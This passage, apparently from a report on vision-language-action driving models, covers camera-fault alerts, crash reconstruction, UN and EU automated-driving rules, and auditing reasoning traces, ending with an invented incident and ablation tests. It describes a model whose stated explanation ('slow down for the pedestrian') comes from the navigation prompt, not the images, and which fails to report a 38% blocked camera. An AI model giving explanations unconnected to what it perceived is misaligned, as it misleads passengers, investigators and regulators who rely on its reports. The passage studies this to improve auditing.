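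To show that an alert is usable, a developer needs three figures for each kind and severity of camera fault: the share of faults that trigger the alert, the seconds of warning it gives, and the false alarms per hour. A detector that checks the cameras once a second and is wrong 0.1% of the time will raise 3.6 false alarms an hour, and a driver who gets that many will soon stop reacting to them.

A remote operator depends even more on what the vehicle sends, because they can't look through the windscreen. If the vehicle sends only a text summary, the operator can't check it. Sending the camera images with the text would let the operator see the mud on the lens. The message should also include the age of each image.

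### Reconstructing a crash

After a crash, an investigator wants to know what the system detected and why it acted as it did. A stored reasoning trace appears to answer both questions, so it is particularly misleading when it isn't grounded in the camera input. The trace is good evidence of what the model wrote at the time and, if the car displayed it, of what the passenger read, but it isn't evidence that the cameras recorded the things described in it.

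Asking the model about the crash afterwards gives even weaker evidence, because the model writes a new explanation, possibly from different camera views and in response to a question that already mentions a collision. An investigator should treat this as a new experiment and always keep its results separate from the original log.

Regulators have concentrated on recorded data. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June. They consist of a Global Technical Regulation, which each participating country can decide how to adopt, and UN Regulation No. 185, which falls under an older agreement in which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals.

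Regulation No. 185 is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It therefore can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

Both sets of rules include a data storage system for automated driving. According to a summary on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, this system should record time-stamped events, such as when someone turns the automation on or off and when the car leaves the conditions it can handle. It should also record the car's movement and sensor information around the time of a collision.

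An April 2026 correction, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), required camera images from 7 seconds before the triggering event to 7 seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs notes that the final version in June changed the recording specifications again, so the 7-second figure comes from the April draft.

These images would help an investigator see the road, but they may not be the images the model used. The recorder might compress them or save images from fewer cameras. Even slight compression could change a model's answer, so rerunning the model on the recorded images might not reproduce the answer it gave in the car. The investigator needs the exact pixels that reached the model.

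Matching the records in time can also be difficult. The EU's rule on event data recorders for cars and vans excludes the date and time of the event and the vehicle's location from the recorded data. An investigator may therefore have to match the crash record to a separate log of traces by speed or braking. A shared event number and clock would avoid this.

*Preparing for UN ADS regulation*, by the British transport research company TRL, describes a sensible way to decide what to store. TRL worked with its collision investigators to divide the available data into "must haves" and "nice to haves". For a driving VLA, the input images are a must-have and the trace is closer to a nice-to-have, because an investigator can regenerate the trace from the images, the other inputs and the right version of the model, but no one can recover the images from the trace.

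### Supporting approval of a vehicle

A manufacturer seeking approval could submit thousands of sensible traces as evidence that its system recognises hazards. If the traces came largely from the language prior, they would make the vehicle look safer than it is, and an assessor who only read them could not tell.

The UN rules make this mistake possible because they rely on a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft Global Technical Regulation, explains that the regulation sets no numerical performance thresholds. For example, the system must detect and respond to relevant objects, but the manufacturer has to argue that its evidence is good enough.

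The same flexibility lets an assessor ask for better evidence. Authorities can require demonstrations, audits and further tests. Manufacturers must also describe the weather, lighting and other conditions in which the system is meant to operate. If a manufacturer includes fog among those conditions and uses traces to support its case, the authority could ask for results from the same test run with clear images, foggy images and no images.

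Suppose a manufacturer submits 1,000 traces from foggy drives, and 940 of them correctly name the main hazard. If the test consists mostly of cars following other cars, the model might still name the right hazard in 900 cases with black frames. The images would then have added only 4 percentage points. The authority should ask for scenes in which the hazard isn't the one the model would guess without the images.

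None of the main rules and standards requires a vehicle to explain its driving decisions in natural language.

| Rule or standard | What it asks for | Explanations in natural language? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Technical Regulation and draft Regulation No. 185 | A safety case, monitoring after sale, recorded driving data | No |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Type approval of fully automated vehicles, including recorded data | No |
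| EU AI Act | Little directly from type-approved vehicles | No |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Authorisation of vehicles, licensing of operators, checks on vehicles in use | No |
| NHTSA's standing general order | Crash reports from companies | No |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Analysis of hazards and evidence of safety | No |

NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) lists six groups of provisions in the draft Global Technical Regulation, covering driving, interaction with users, the manufacturer's safety management, testing, the safety case and monitoring after sale. The requirements for user interaction include immediate feedback on whether an attempt to turn on the automation has worked, and a light or a sound could provide this feedback.

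*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. The AI Act adds little directly, because Article 2(2) exempts type-approved vehicles from most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI. Instead, the European Commission has to take those duties into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

Britain's rules are less settled. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to shape British technical requirements, but the government still has to write much of the secondary legislation and guidance under the 2024 Act. The US has no federal regulation of this kind. The Global Technical Regulation doesn't automatically change US law, and Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy its text into US rules. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so they may face pressure to produce good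 evidence from investigators after a crash rather than from an authority before sale.

The two ISO standards are voluntary. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design can't handle the conditions, such as when fog obscures an undamaged camera's view. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj argue that a model's explanations help engineers who certify software under these standards. Their argument doesn't imply that the standards require explanations.

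Since the rules don't require traces, a manufacturer that submits them is making an extra claim about its system. The authority should expect the same quality of evidence for that claim as for a claim about braking distance.

### Can anyone audit a reasoning trace?

Developers often defend traces by comparing models that produce them with ordinary planners, which output a path and give no reason for it. Priyadershi and Frtunikj write that a model with traces can be "interrogated, audited, and trusted in ways a black-box planner cannot". They acknowledge that this is of little practical use if the model copes badly with degraded cameras.

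Tang and colleagues are more cautious because a trace may only rationalise the action. They think researchers should judge driving explanations by their connection to the action, not only by whether the text is coherent.

They also point out that the mistakes that matter in an explanation differ from those that matter in driving. A rubbish bin and a stalled car are described in very different words, but a driver has to steer around both. A trace that confuses them is wrong, but the path may still be safe. Kaufman's participants would probably have rated the car lower for that error. An explanation such as "slow down for the stalled car" may also be accurate even though the system brakes too late. An internal prediction that no one can read may prevent more collisions than either explanation, so an authority that required readable reasons could end up favouring the less safe system.

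The disagreement is partly about what an audit involves. The sceptics are right if it means checking that traces make sense, because a language model can produce sensible text without seeing the road. But the developers have a good argument if auditors treat each trace as a claim to test. If the trace says "Slow down for the cyclist", an engineer can erase the cyclist and run the model again. With only a path, the engineer would have no such clue about where to start.

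But even a trace that passes this test may not explain the car's behaviour, because the path may depend mainly on something else, as Alpamayo 1.5's seems to. An auditor therefore needs to test the path separately, and should keep the trace as a lead even if it turns out to be wrong.

### A record of one incident

This incident and its numbers are invented, but the record could be used for a real one. At dusk, a car with a four-camera driving VLA approaches a crossing at 36 kilometres an hour, or 10 metres per second, with a right turn planned just beyond the crossing. A pedestrian steps out with a shopping trolley, and the car hits the trolley. Two seconds before the collision, when the trolley was 17 metres away, the model generated the text "Slow down for the pedestrian at the crossing."

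| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Collision at 17:42:10.0, with one clock and one event number for all records |
| Raw frames | Four cameras, from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after, at full size and as the model received them |
| Camera status | Wide front camera 38% blocked from 17:31, other cameras normal, no alert to anyone |
| Other inputs | Sixteen past positions, the full prompt, and the instruction "turn right after the crossing" |
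| Model | Version number, a checksum to identify the exact weights, software settings, random seed |
| Explanation | "Slow down for the pedestrian at the crossing", at 17:42:08.0, on the passenger's screen |
| Path and controls | A plan to travel 17.6 metres in the next 2 seconds, with light braking |

Storing the model's exact input takes little space. At the image size that Alpamayo 1.5 uses, one uncompressed frame takes about 0.55 megabytes. Four cameras at ten frames a second produce 560 frames in 14 seconds, or about 310 megabytes. The same frames at full size take about 3.5 gigabytes. The car can keep overwriting the oldest frames and save the recent ones permanently only after a collision or hard braking. The images may show passers-by, so the manufacturer has to control who can open them.

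In the raw frames, mud on the wide front camera covers the part of the crossing where the pedestrian stepped out. The telephoto camera's view is too narrow to include that spot, and a parked van blocks the view from the right. The cameras may therefore not have detected the pedestrian, but an investigator who read only the trace would conclude that they had and that the planning was at fault.

The investigator first reruns the model with the same inputs, settings and random seed. The model produces the same trace and path, so the record is complete enough for further tests. If the output had differed, the investigator would have had to find what the record was missing before continuing.

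Next, the investigator runs the model 20 times in each of five conditions, using the same 20 new random seeds and the same ego history in every condition. To get clear images, the investigator cleans the lens, returns to the crossing at dusk and films it with and without a dummy pedestrian.

| Images and instruction | Traces that mention a pedestrian | Average planned distance over 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
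| Original frames | 18 of 20 | 17.6 m |
| Black frames | 17 of 20 | 17.8 m |
| Black frames, no crossing in the instruction | 2 of 20 | 17.9 m |
| Clear frames, empty crossing | 1 of 20 | 17.7 m |
| Clear frames, dummy on the crossing | 20 of 20 | 11.2 m |

A pedestrian appears in the model's traces almost as often with black frames as with the original ones. These mentions seem to come from the word "crossing" in the navigation instruction, because they nearly disappear when the investigator removes that word. The explanation on the passenger's screen was therefore true only by luck.

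Twenty runs are enough to establish the large differences in this table but not the small ones. The gap between 18 and 17 is 5 percentage points, but with so few runs the true gap could be as large as 25. To rule out any contribution from the muddy images, the investigator would need more runs; 200 in each condition would reduce the uncertainty to about 7 points either way.

The planned distances help to locate the fault. The light braking on the day was probably for the turn, since the car plans about the same distance when the crossing is empty and when it has no images. With clear images of the dummy, it plans to travel only 11.2 metres in two seconds and to be almost stationary by then, well short of the trolley's position. The planner can therefore respond to a pedestrian that the cameras record, at least in this situation.

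The investigator can now move from the planning to the camera status log. The wide front camera had been 38% blocked for eleven minutes before the collision, and the car kept describing the view ahead without alerting anyone.
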